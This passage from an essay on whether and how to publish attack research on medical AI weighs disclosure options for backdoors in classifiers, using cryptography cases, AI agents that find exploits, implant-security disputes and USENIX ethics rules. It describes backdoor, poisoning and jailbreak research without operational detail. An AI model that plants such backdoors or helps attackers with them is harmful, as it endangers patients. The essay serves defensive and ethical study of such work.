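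Shevlane and Dafoe argue that openness helps security less in AI than in ordinary software, mainly because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits. These habits are on average harder to patch than software, although they expect some defence to work in many cases. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People would find it hard to stop recognising each other by voice, because the habit is useful and deeply ingrained. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

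Shevlane and Dafoe's reason doesn't transfer directly to medical backdoors, because it concerns people who use AI as a weapon, whereas a backdoor is a fault in the AI itself. A backdoor resembles the master key more than a software bug, even though medical classifiers are digital systems, which they consider the easiest kind to patch. A trained network has no faulty line of code to replace, and the weakness comes from the way networks learn. Prompt repair of medical foundation models, for example, usually weakened the trigger without eliminating it. Their conclusion may therefore hold for backdoors, though for a different reason.

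Even without a patch, defenders can record where their models came from or have a radiologist read each scan independently. They can also withdraw a vulnerable system. A recent example from cryptography is HAWK, a digital signature method submitted to NIST as protection against future quantum computers. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's evaluation after an AI model found a weakness that roughly halved its effective key strength.

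HAWK could be withdrawn because it was still a candidate. Publishing attack studies likewise helps hospitals most before they buy, when they can still write conditions about backdoors into the contract. A hospital that already relies on a closed product has fewer options.

Even in ordinary software, flaws are easy to patch only if someone has time to write and check the fixes. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* described maintainers of the Linux operating system as "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI tools had found. Two months later, the site's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that AI was also producing many of the fixes.

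### The case against secrecy

Cryptographers have long published their algorithms so that as many people as possible can try to break them. Their case against secrecy is that other people will find hidden weaknesses anyway, and that users can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends the same adversarial approach for AI.

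The HAWK case supports the claim about rediscovery. Working largely on its own, the AI model took about 60 hours to find a weakness that two years of expert review had missed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported a more serious case, in which researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so the case is better evidence that several groups can find such weaknesses than that they will find the same ones.

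The weeks before the statement showed how secrecy can confuse the public. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported on December 1 that rumours had spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken the widely used RSA encryption. Anthropic had just published four papers on a different kind of encryption. They showed no immediate danger, but that reassurance covered only the published work. The next day, US authorities warned about other discoveries without giving details. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

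Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Yet the December case also shows that partial secrecy can work. The companies named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods, but users could still follow the advice to move to newer standards, because these already existed and did not have the weaknesses.

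The day before the statement, Goldwasser (2026) published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports responsible disclosure but opposes slowing research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries.

The rediscovery argument applies well to the general method of backdooring medical classifiers, since anyone with a computer and a public dataset can study it. Secrecy would also do harm, because a hospital that had never heard of backdoors might take high accuracy as proof that a classifier was safe.

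Cryptography benefits from openness partly because outside experts can examine the algorithms in use, but most hospitals and independent researchers can't examine the weights or training data of a commercial classifier. Publishing attacks will therefore protect patients less if the products stay closed.

### Releasing only part of a study

Researchers can publish a result without releasing everything that produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe list basic findings, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things that can be released separately, each useful to different people. Releasing code mostly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper.

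*FORGE* (2026), a study of poisoned documents that mislead AI research assistants, describes the weakness and gives enough of the method for other researchers to check the results and compare defences, but withholds the optimised documents and the automated tools. Its stated reason for publishing is that people can't develop countermeasures without a threat model.

Other proposals give selected people access to more material than the public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure. At one level, researchers share sensitive material with vetted colleagues who repeat the experiment. At another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) deals with comparisons between AI systems, which, unlike reports of a single defect, rank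 products in public. It recommends publishing overall results and sharing the detailed evidence only with affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

These options seriously challenge the premise that nothing short of full publication would do as much good. The best reply is that publication lets outsiders find mistakes. When Dey and Islam reran a published backdoor attack, for example, the trigger worked far less often than originally reported. In the 2020 medical study, the brain-scan figures match those for EEG in an earlier version, which readers can see only because both versions are public. A small group of vetted reviewers might have missed either problem.

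This reply strongly supports publishing the threat model, the main steps of the method, and the success rates with their baselines, since outsiders need all of these to check a claim. It gives much weaker support for releasing a poisoned model or a program that creates triggers automatically. Giving only vetted researchers access to these could serve most of the same purposes, but somebody has to do the vetting, and small hospitals or researchers in poorer countries may find it hard to qualify.

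Withholding can also fail. After OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students built and published their own version, partly to show how easy it was. They showed that skilled people could get around the restriction, but not that every potential misuser could.

### Three kinds of paper

Whether the four premises support publication depends on the paper. The table compares a first demonstration on a new kind of data, an attack designed to withstand known defences, and a detection study that includes a simple attack. Its examples are the 2020 EEG experiments, the 2020 heartbeat study and the 2026 search for poisoned X-rays.

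| | First demonstration | Defence-resistant attack | Detection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders learn | That a kind of system is exposed | That a defence they may trust can fail | How to find poisoned data |
| What attackers gain | An idea and a possible target | A method that few could develop alone | Little from the attack, something from the detector |
| Can defenders act? | Yes, by controlling data and models | Only if they have another defence | Yes, if they have the training data |
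| Would a restricted release do as well? | Often, without attack tools | Partly, with access for defence researchers | Usually not |
| Verdict | Publish the finding | Publish the failure, restrict the tools | Publish in full |

The first demonstration of an attack is useful mainly for its finding. Defenders need to know what access the attack required, how often it worked and what the baseline was, but few need code to reproduce it. Some researchers release everything anyway. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) published code and data with a new attack on language models in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, along with findings that could help build a defence. The case for publishing also weakens with repetition, because a tenth demonstration on similar images adds much less information than the first.

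The defence-resistant attack is the hardest case. A hospital that relies on pruning needs to know that pruning can fail. Researchers who develop defences also need the details of the attack, because each defence needs its own adaptive test and they may want to adapt the attack to a new defence. That is a good reason to give them access, but not to release a ready-made tool to everyone. The benefit and danger of publishing both depend on how widely the defence is used. If no hospital prunes its classifiers, the result is less urgent for defenders, but an attacker also gains little from knowing how to evade pruning.

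The case for full release is strongest for detection studies, because developers can run the detector on their own data and the attack is already familiar. But an attacker can also study a published detector to learn what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe describe such an effect with fake news articles. When researchers removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they trained the detector on many new examples. A secret detector is harder to evade deliberately, but outsiders can't check whether it works, and other developers can't use it.

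### What AI agents change

AI agents can now read papers, write code and run experiments with little supervision. This could weaken or strengthen the premise that attackers gain little from publication. An agent that follows instructions well could let unskilled people use a published method, so publishing would do more harm. But withholding the paper would achieve little if the agent could also work out the method by itself. The table extends the invented example of 100 people with a motive and access.

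| | Could attack without the paper | Could attack with the paper | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Agents that can only follow a published method | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Agents that can also rediscover the method | 55 | 60 | 5 |

Publication makes the least difference in the last case, yet four times as many people can carry out the attack as before agents existed. Less harm from publishing therefore doesn't mean that patients are safer.

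In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) adds that the signatories also expected AI to help defenders fix old weaknesses. The letter is a forecast, and several of its signatories sell AI. If it is right, AI agents could help outsiders break into the systems that hold training data and scans. The difficulty of doing so is a large part of what now protects hospitals from backdoors, and withholding backdoor papers would not stop agents from making it easier.

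The evidence for rediscovery is more direct. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. HAWK is a similar example from mathematics, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the same model also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

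Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well seven AI agents could exploit and repair software flaws that had no public description or fix. The tests used five environments, and the agents sometimes received hints about where to look. Average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, so secrecy did not fully protect the software. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in the other three. In two of those three, every repair score was zero.

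The hints raised repair scores in three of the five environments, which suggests that information about a flaw can also help defenders who use agents. But in 92 of 524 tests in which a defender had stopped the first attack, another attack still worked. Heldt and colleagues chose the software from their own areas of expertise and scored attacks and repairs by different criteria, so the comparison may not hold for software in general.

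None of these experiments involved a medical classifier. Experts also chose the targets and set up the tests, so the results don't show what unskilled people can do. Anthropic and OpenAI made their December discoveries with unreleased models, and both are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A non-expert using a public model may therefore still gain more from a published method than a well-equipped laboratory would. A fairer test would compare how many people at different skill levels succeed at the same task on a research network, with and without the paper.

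Agents hardly affect the decision to publish a simple patch trigger, because the method is already public and easy to use. They matter more for attacks designed to withstand defences. If skilled groups can rediscover such a method within months, withholding it only gains time. That time may still be valuable if developers use it to test a better defence.

Agents also weaken the common compromise of publishing the paper but not the code. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could assume that less skilled attackers would find a paper hard to use without code. An agent that can write the missing program from a detailed description removes much of that protection. To keep a defence-resistant attack from less skilled attackers, researchers would now also have to leave out important steps of the method, which would make their results harder for other scientists to check.

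## When to delay or withhold a finding about a medical system

Researchers who decide to publish an attack still have to choose when to publish it, how much detail to give and whom to tell first. These choices are harder in medicine, because news of a flaw can frighten patients into giving up a treatment they need. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents a thought experiment about this dilemma, modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone must choose between two bad outcomes.

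### An implant that nobody can repair

In the thought experiment, a company makes the only implant of its kind, which extends a patient's life by ten years on average. The company goes bankrupt when about 85,000 people in the United States have the implant, and doctors continue to implant the remaining stock. Researchers then discover a flaw in the implant's software that could let an attacker significantly harm patients. With the company gone, nobody can update it.

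Kohno and colleagues deliberately make the case unrealistic by also assuming that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that other developers would learn nothing from hearing about it. The researchers can either tell nobody or tell the government, the health care industry and the public. They cannot tell only the doctors, because the news would leak.

If the researchers withhold the finding, patients keep the benefit of the implant but can't decide for themselves whether to accept a flawed device. Publishing it may lead some patients to refuse the implant or have it removed, and others may live in fear of an attack. The scenario also assumes that most patients would rather not have known about the flaw.

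A consequentialist judges an action by its results. Kohno and colleagues use utilitarianism, a version that adds up the effects on everyone's well-being. On this view, the researchers should tell nobody, because disclosure would shorten lives, spread fear, go against most patients' wishes and prevent no attacks. If 1% of the 85,000 patients gave up the implant and each lost five years of life, disclosure would take away about 4,250 years of life and save none.

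A Kantian starts from duties and rights. People can reason about their own lives, so others must not treat them merely as a means to an end, even a good one. Hiding the flaw would violate patients' right to informed consent. On this view, the researchers should disclose it, even though most patients would have preferred not to know.

The two analyses rest on the same facts but differ on whether a benefit to patients can justify making a decision for them. One could challenge the Kantian answer on its own terms, since informed consent is about risks that matter to a decision, and a flaw that nobody will exploit is arguably not a risk. A Kantian could reply that the patient should judge what matters. Doctors could avoid some of this conflict by asking patients before surgery whether they would want to hear about a flaw that nobody can fix, since a patient who says no has exercised the right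 to decide.

### Changing the facts

| What changes | Consequentialist answer | Kantian answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tell nobody | Tell the public |
| The maker can fix the flaw | Tell the maker first | Tell the maker first |
| Patients can switch to another device | Less reason for silence | Tell the public |
| Disclosure would lead to some attacks | Compare the expected harms | Weigh the right to know against the rights of those attacked |
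| An attack is already under way | Warn patients now, without the method | Warn patients now, without the method |

If an alternative device exists, disclosure does less harm, because patients who give up the implant don't lose all of its benefit. But removing an implant is risky, and a consequentialist would still see no benefit in disclosure while the chance of an attack is zero. They would favor disclosure only if the flaw posed a real danger that switching devices would reduce.

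If attacks are possible, the Kantian answer is no longer simple either. Kohno and colleagues point out that if disclosure led attackers to compromise more devices, the researchers would also have to consider the rights of the patients using those devices. Once an attack has begun, withholding the method may still keep it from imitators, though not from the people already using it, so there is a reason to warn patients without explaining how the attack works.

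When a maker can fix the flaw, the best choice depends on timing. In related scenarios, Kohno and colleagues assume that a fix takes six months, that attackers would find the flaw on their own after a year, and that they would need three months to exploit it after publication. The table shows how long users would be exposed to attack. The last column is a calculation from the same assumptions.

| | Tell only the maker | Publish at once | Tell the maker, publish after three months |
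|---|---|---|---|
| Maker starts on a fix immediately | 0 months | 3 months | 0 months |
| Maker ignores private reports | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Of the first two options, telling only the maker is better as long as the maker is less likely than not to ignore the warning. Setting a deadline does at least as well as either option in both cases. This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers warn those who can fix a weakness and publish after an agreed time. The deadline fails if the maker uses the warning to block publication in court, a possibility that Kohno and colleagues also consider.

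### The defibrillator study of 2008

Kohno had faced a real version of this problem. He co-wrote *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008), which examined a defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. The implant monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock if its rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio with a device called a programmer.

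The team worked out part of the radio protocol and then imitated the programmer with its own equipment. In laboratory tests, the researchers read the patient's name and diagnosis, which the implant sent unencrypted. They also changed the implant's treatment settings, made it deliver a shock, and found that they could keep its radio active, which might drain the battery. They worked within several centimetres of the implant and did not try to extend the range.

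Halperin and colleagues named the manufacturer and model, described their equipment and listed which attacks had worked. They deliberately left out details that would have let a reader use the paper as a guide to attacking patients. They also broke with usual practice in security research by not describing how an attacker might approach a patient or what the attack would do to them. For each weakness they proposed a remedy or suggested where to look for one, and they built prototypes of three defences that draw no power from the implant's battery. One sounds a warning when someone tries to communicate with the implant.

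Unlike the researchers in the thought experiment, the team had something to teach other developers. They knew of no attacker who had harmed a patient through an implant, but newer models were beginning to use longer-range radio, and they wanted to address the risks before devices became more complex. The short range made the immediate danger to patients small, and the main benefit would come from better designs in future. Both were reasons to publish the finding without the instructions.

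### The St. Jude dispute of 2016

On August 25, 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. The claims came from MedSec, a security research company. According to the report, Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec would receive payment linked to the profits. Hedge Fund Alpha reposted the report as *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*.

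The report described one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery. Both relied on St. Jude's home monitors, which collect data from the implant and could be bought second-hand by anyone for about $35. The two firms withheld technical details that could help attackers, and gave US agencies a version of the report. But they did not warn St. Jude before publishing. They argued that the company had left serious flaws in place despite a government investigation in 2014, that they could not trust it to put patients before profits, and that patients had a right to know.

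St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms, as Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reported. Outside experts disagreed about the evidence. University of Michigan researchers reproduced the error messages that supposedly showed a crashed implant, but found that an implant that was not properly plugged in could produce the same messages, according to the university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). Kevin Fu, a member of the Michigan team who had also worked on the 2008 study, told SecurityWeek that the report was inconclusive, not false.

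A team working for Muddy Waters' lawyers then tested a different claim, that a modified home monitor could order a defibrillator to deliver a shock without first coming close to the patient. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a paid member of the team, describes the test in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. In under three hours, the team modified a second-hand monitor and sent commands to an implant from several feet away. A single fixed code worked in place of the normal authentication. Green stresses that a mass attack through the company's servers remained hypothetical.

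The FDA confirmed in January 2017 that hackers could gain remote access to the devices. It knew of no patients who had been harmed and judged that the benefits of the home monitor outweighed the risk (Fortune's *St. Jude Releases Cyber Updates For Heart Devices After U.S. Probe*, 2017). CISA's advisory *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credited MedSec with finding a flaw in the monitor and rated its severity at 8.9 out of 10. It also said that exploiting the flaw would take a highly skilled attacker, whereas Muddy Waters had written of "low level hackers".

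The FDA also found evidence that the two firms had been right to distrust St. Jude. Its warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017), went to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude that January. An assessment that St. Jude commissioned in 2014 had identified a universal unlock code in its defibrillators as an exploitable hazard. St. Jude did not carry the findings accurately into its risk ratings, which made several poorly controlled risks look acceptable. The FDA criticised St. Jude for issuing a fix in response to the 2016 report without fully investigating the cause.

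The first repair, an update for the home monitors, came four and a half months after the report. The FDA approved an update for the pacemakers after a year, as BioSpace reported, and one for the defibrillators in April 2018, almost 20 months after the report. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, calls the pacemaker action the FDA's first recall over a cybersecurity risk. The recall was a software update, so patients did not need a new implant.

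The dispute is therefore a mixed precedent. MedSec had found real weaknesses, and publicity probably sped up the repairs. But some of the published evidence was poor, and the financial arrangement rewarded claims that would lower St. Jude's share price, whether or not they helped patients. The two firms' distrust of St. Jude also does not explain why they published before the FDA had time to act.

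A cardiologist on MedSec's board was telling his patients to unplug their home monitors, while the FDA told patients to keep using their devices as instructed, according to TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016). The first repair arrived through those monitors, so a patient who left one unplugged would have missed both the repair and the remote monitoring of their heart.

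### Does a backdoor study call for more delay or less?

St. Jude was a single manufacturer that could send updates to identified devices used by hundreds of thousands of patients. Feasibility studies of backdoors usually involve no such manufacturer, devices or patients. For example, no hospital used the 2020 study's heartbeat networks.

This weakens the case for delay, because a delay protects people only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. A delay usually ends when a fix is ready, but here there may never be one. The researchers also cannot warn everyone at risk in private, because that group includes any developer who uses outside data or pre-trained models, and a warning to so many people would soon become public.

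Backdoors also take longer to exploit than many other flaws. Someone who learns how to plant one must still get poisoned data or a tampered model into a product, then wait for the developer to finish it and for hospitals to install it, whereas someone who learns how to attack an existing implant can threaten patients as soon as they have the equipment. Publication gives developers a head start because they can begin checking their data the day the paper appears, although many may not do so.

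The lack of a fix can also be a reason to withhold material, because a good tool for hiding triggers could stay useful to attackers for years and a mistake in publishing it would be hard to undo. Releasing the tool six months later would do almost the same damage, so this is a reason to withhold it indefinitely, not to delay the whole paper. A delay makes sense if it has a natural end, for example if other researchers are already testing a defence against the attack.

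If someone can act on a finding, the researchers should tell them before publishing and set a deadline. A website hosting a tampered model can remove the file, and a supplier that built its classifier on a public model found to contain a backdoor can check its products. The accidental backdoor in a public image collection, described earlier, shows that researchers can come across a real one while testing a method.

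### Five ways to release a finding

| Option | What defenders lose | What attackers are denied |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, including code and backdoored models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paper without attack code | Time spent rebuilding the attack to test defences | A ready-made tool |
| Paper for everyone, tools for vetted researchers | Help from people who don't qualify, such as small hospitals | The tools, unless someone leaks them |
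| Notice to affected parties, then publication | Protection for everyone else during the delay | The method, for as long as the delay lasts |
| Notice alone | Outside checks, public pressure and any warning to others | The method, unless they discover it or it leaks |

For the first demonstration of an attack on public data, publishing the paper without the attack code is usually the best choice. Halperin and colleagues did something similar in 2008, but withholding code protects less now that AI agents may be able to write it.

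Vetted access suits attacks designed to get past known defences. AI companies already use a similar arrangement. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A university group would find vetted access harder to run, because it would have to check applicants and keep the files secure for years.

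For a backdoor in a named product or a hosted model, it is best to notify the company privately and then publish. Notifying the company without publishing is the hardest option to defend, as the St. Jude case shows. St. Jude received a private warning about its universal code in 2014, but the FDA found that the company's risk ratings still did not properly reflect the warning. Patients learned of the problem more than two years later, from an investment firm.

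Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings before releasing a joint statement in December 2026, and they kept their methods secret. In July, Anthropic had publicly described its attacks on HAWK and a weakened version of AES, neither of which affected systems in use. Withholding the December methods gives users time to switch to newer standards. Hospitals have no comparable replacement for classifiers that might contain a backdoor, so the same secrecy would help them less.

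### What patients should hear, and from whom

Alarm can harm patients, who might ask for surgery to remove a working implant or refuse to get one. In a survey reported by Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, more than half of patients with heart devices said they would be very worried if their device were recalled, and 16% had felt more nervous since recent recalls. According to *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations* (2024), no cyberattack on a patient with a heart implant had become public. The FDA's 2017 warning letter, by contrast, links a death to an ordinary battery defect in St. Jude's defibrillators.

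Patients also need information to protect themselves. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (2026) reports that when some older heart devices could not accept the 2018 update, patients could have the radio switched off. Even when a repair is available, getting it may depend on patients knowing about it. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports that an estimated 465,000 people were at risk from the St. Jude flaws, and that in one study only 25% of patients received the software update at their next clinic visit. None of those updates caused a pacing failure.

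Patients can do much less with the findings of a backdoor feasibility study. The invented hospital performs 10,000 scans a year, of which 500 show disease. If an alarming headline led 2% of patients to refuse their scan, ten of them would have the disease, and the classifier would have found it in nine. An attack on 20 patients would cause about 17 extra missed diagnoses. If such an attack happened at only one hospital in a thousand each year, the expected number per hospital would be 0.017, so the headline would cause about 500 times as many missed diagnoses as the attack.

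The comparison changes if the hospital has good evidence of an attack, because the 17 missed diagnoses are then likely. The hospital can prevent further ones by withdrawing the classifier and having radiologists read the scans. The real attack rate and the share of patients who would refuse a scan are unknown, but the example shows why a known backdoor needs a different warning from a laboratory result.

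Fear of causing alarm is not a good reason to withhold a finding from hospitals and regulators, who can act on it without frightening anyone. A manufacturer could also use that fear as an excuse to protect its sales, so it should not be the one to decide whether to withhold a finding. Kohno and colleagues suggest that in a real case the FDA might decide and work with health care providers on the wording. Patients would probably welcome this. In the same survey of heart patients, 79% wanted to hear about a recall from their cardiologist, 14% from the manufacturer and 2% from the media.

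A patient's right to informed consent supports telling patients, if they ask, whether software reads their scan and whether a clinician also reads it independently, but it does not require briefing them on every laboratory attack on medical classifiers. If a hospital discovers that its classifier has a backdoor, it should have clinicians re-read the scans that the software cleared and tell every patient whose diagnosis may have been wrong, because those patients may still need treatment.

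## What researchers owe when they publish an attack study

Researchers usually decide late in a project when to publish and whom to warn. By then they have chosen a question, used patients' data and perhaps built a tampered model, and they have duties at each of those steps too.

The Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted biomedical research ethics to computing, is the closest thing to a shared code for this work. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (weighing benefits against harms), justice, and respect for law and public interest. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that the US Department of Homeland Security has archived the report without replacing it. The table applies these principles to medical backdoors.

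| Stage | Duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Ask a question whose answer would help defenders | Otherwise the study creates a risk and no benefit |
| Before | Use patient data lawfully and only as patients have agreed | Consent to care or research is not consent to every use |
| During | Keep tests away from live clinical systems and public repositories | A mistake could reach patients, and nobody can recall downloaded copies |
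| During | Test defences alongside the attack | Developers need to know what to do about the weakness |
| After | Notify anyone specifically exposed | They can act before attackers read the paper |
| After | Claim no more than the evidence supports | Hospitals and patients act on the claims |
| After | Give reasons for releasing or withholding code and tampered models | Release is irreversible, and readers can check the reasoning |

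Whether an attacker can put a backdoor into an ECG network is now a fairly weak research question, because the answer is likely yes and developers could do little with it. It would be better to study whether fine-tuning every layer removes the backdoor, since developers would learn whether a step they already take protects them.

A case from ordinary software shows why researchers should keep tests away from public repositories. To find out whether open-source projects would accept flawed code, researchers submitted some to the Linux operating system without the maintainers' consent. A leading conference accepted the paper, but it was later withdrawn amid wide criticism. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the researchers' ethics board had decided the study did not involve human subjects. Uploading a backdoored heart classifier to see who downloads it would repeat the mistake of testing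 people without their consent, and would also put patients at risk. Wang and colleagues were right to upload nothing in 2020, though this left a gap in their evidence. A team that wants to fill the gap could ask a hosting site for permission to test the site's checks in a private area.

Researchers still have duties to patients after the experiment ends. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack on medical models that interpret images and text. The study used public datasets and others that only approved users can download, and it reports that the team followed the licences. A poisoned copy of such a dataset still contains patient data, so a licence that forbids sharing the original may also forbid sharing the copy.

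### Warning those who are exposed

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, recommend warning the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. If the weakness is in a freely available model, they advise researchers to make a reasonable effort to contact its developers or the site that hosts it. A team that attacks a published medical model such as MedCLIP would therefore write to the model's developers, even if no hospital is known to use it.

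A warning helps only if the company has a way to receive it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting weaknesses, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Six policies accepted reports of data poisoning and one excluded them.

Researchers may also fear legal action. Among company policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised some legal protection to people who report weaknesses, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention it. The companies came from a market-research firm's lists of AI products, so the figures don't show how makers of medical devices would respond. If a company has no channel for reporting weaknesses, or a weakness affects many companies, researchers can ask a coordinating body such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA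 to pass on the warning.

### Stakeholder analysis

In 2025 USENIX, an association that runs one of the four leading computer-security conferences, began requiring an ethics section in every paper but let authors choose their own approach. For 2026 the conference asked for a stakeholder analysis in an appendix of up to one page, unless authors could justify an alternative. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that the research may affect, including the researchers.

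The analysis has five parts:

1. List the stakeholders, and describe how the experiments affected each one and how publication may affect them.
2. State the ethical principles applied, with the Menlo Report as a starting point.
3. Identify possible harms, including violations of rights that cause no tangible damage.
4. Describe the steps taken to reduce those harms, and the harms that remain.
5. Explain the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

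If the principles point to different decisions, authors have to explain how they chose between them. They can't rely on earlier researchers having done something similar. Approval from a university ethics board is not enough either, because USENIX doesn't expect such boards to understand computer-security research well. USENIX also tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do a study, or not to publish it.

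### An imagined ECG study

In this invented example, a university team puts a backdoor into its own copy of a public pre-trained ECG network, so that the network labels abnormal recordings "normal" when they contain a small added pulse. The team uses a public dataset and tests on patients whose recordings it did not use for training. The trigger works on 92% of abnormal recordings, against a baseline of 9%. Pruning does not remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning every layer reduces the success rate to 15%.

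| Stakeholder | How the study or paper could affect them | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Their recordings are in the dataset; an attack could hide a heart problem; alarm could put them off monitoring | Follows the licence, tries to identify nobody, and says it tested no product |
| Clinicians | May trust ECG software too much or too little | Asks cardiologists whether they notice the pulse, and reports the answer |
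| Manufacturers | May use the same pre-trained network or rely on pruning | Warns known users of the network 90 days before publication |
| Dataset curators | May face doubts about data that are in fact clean | Says that it altered only its own copy, and does not share that copy |
| Model hosts | Could end up distributing the tampered model | Uploads no tampered model, and sends hosts its findings |
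| Other researchers | Need to check the results and test new defences | Releases the evaluation code and all success rates with baselines |
| Attackers | Learn that pruning can fail | Withholds the tampered model and the program that designs triggers |

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who are involved in the research, from indirect ones, who feel its consequences. Its worked examples class attackers as direct in some cases and indirect in others, so a clear account of the effects matters more than the label.

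The team then applies the four principles. Respect for persons and respect for law mainly concern the patients' recordings, which the team uses under the dataset's licence. For justice, the team considers small hospitals without a cardiologist to reread every trace, which may be most at risk but are the least likely to read a security paper. The team therefore writes a plain summary and sends it to a health-sector security body.

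Following the principle of beneficence, the team decides to do the study because it can show developers which of two common steps, pruning or fine-tuning, removes the backdoor, and the experiments endanger no patient. The team decides to publish so that developers who rely on pruning can switch to fine-tuning.

The paper could still do harm, because a skilled reader, perhaps with an AI agent, could rebuild the trigger program from it. The team acknowledges this and says it assumes few such readers also have access to a manufacturer's models. If fine-tuning had failed too, developers would have gained less from the paper, and the team would have had a stronger reason to leave out parts of the method.

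### The conflict with open science

USENIX also requires authors to share the data, code and other material behind a paper when they submit it. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference rejects papers whose authors do not comply, even after conditional acceptance. This sharing requirement can conflict with the ethics rule. In the ECG example, the trigger program is the most dangerous item to release, but other researchers would need it to check exactly how the team made its triggers.

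The 2026 call for papers allows authors to withhold material if they explain why. Acceptable reasons include licence restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the risk that attackers will use a method before a defence is in place. The last reason fits a software flaw that will soon have a patch. For a backdoor method, authors should say what would lead them to release the material, or that they never expect to release it.

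Authors have to make this decision before they submit. If they share a tampered model with reviewers through a public link, acceptance depends on keeping the model public. They can still delay the paper itself. According to USENIX's instructions for accepted papers, authors could request an embargo until the conference opened on August 12, 2026. For papers accepted in December 2025, that allowed a delay of about eight months, far more than the 60 to 90 days' notice that Lent and colleagues recommend.

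### What researchers do in practice

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024, before USENIX made ethics sections compulsory. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Disclosure of weaknesses came up in 257 papers, but only 159 weighed risks against benefits, and 36 mentioned the Menlo Report.

Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only about a fifth of the rest. Most backdoor studies use stored data and would fall into the second group. Many of the papers that did not discuss ethics presented proofs or system designs, so the omission was not always serious. Some authors may also have considered ethics without writing about it.

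Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, searched the same conferences' papers for words related to ethics and found them in 22.3% of the 2024 papers, close to the 27% in the manual review. Such words were almost absent in the late 2000s, so practice has improved.

Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on the security of language systems, published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics. None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure or discussed dual use, although 37% mentioned misuse, which the reviewers counted separately. The reviewers found no usable public code for 36% of the papers.

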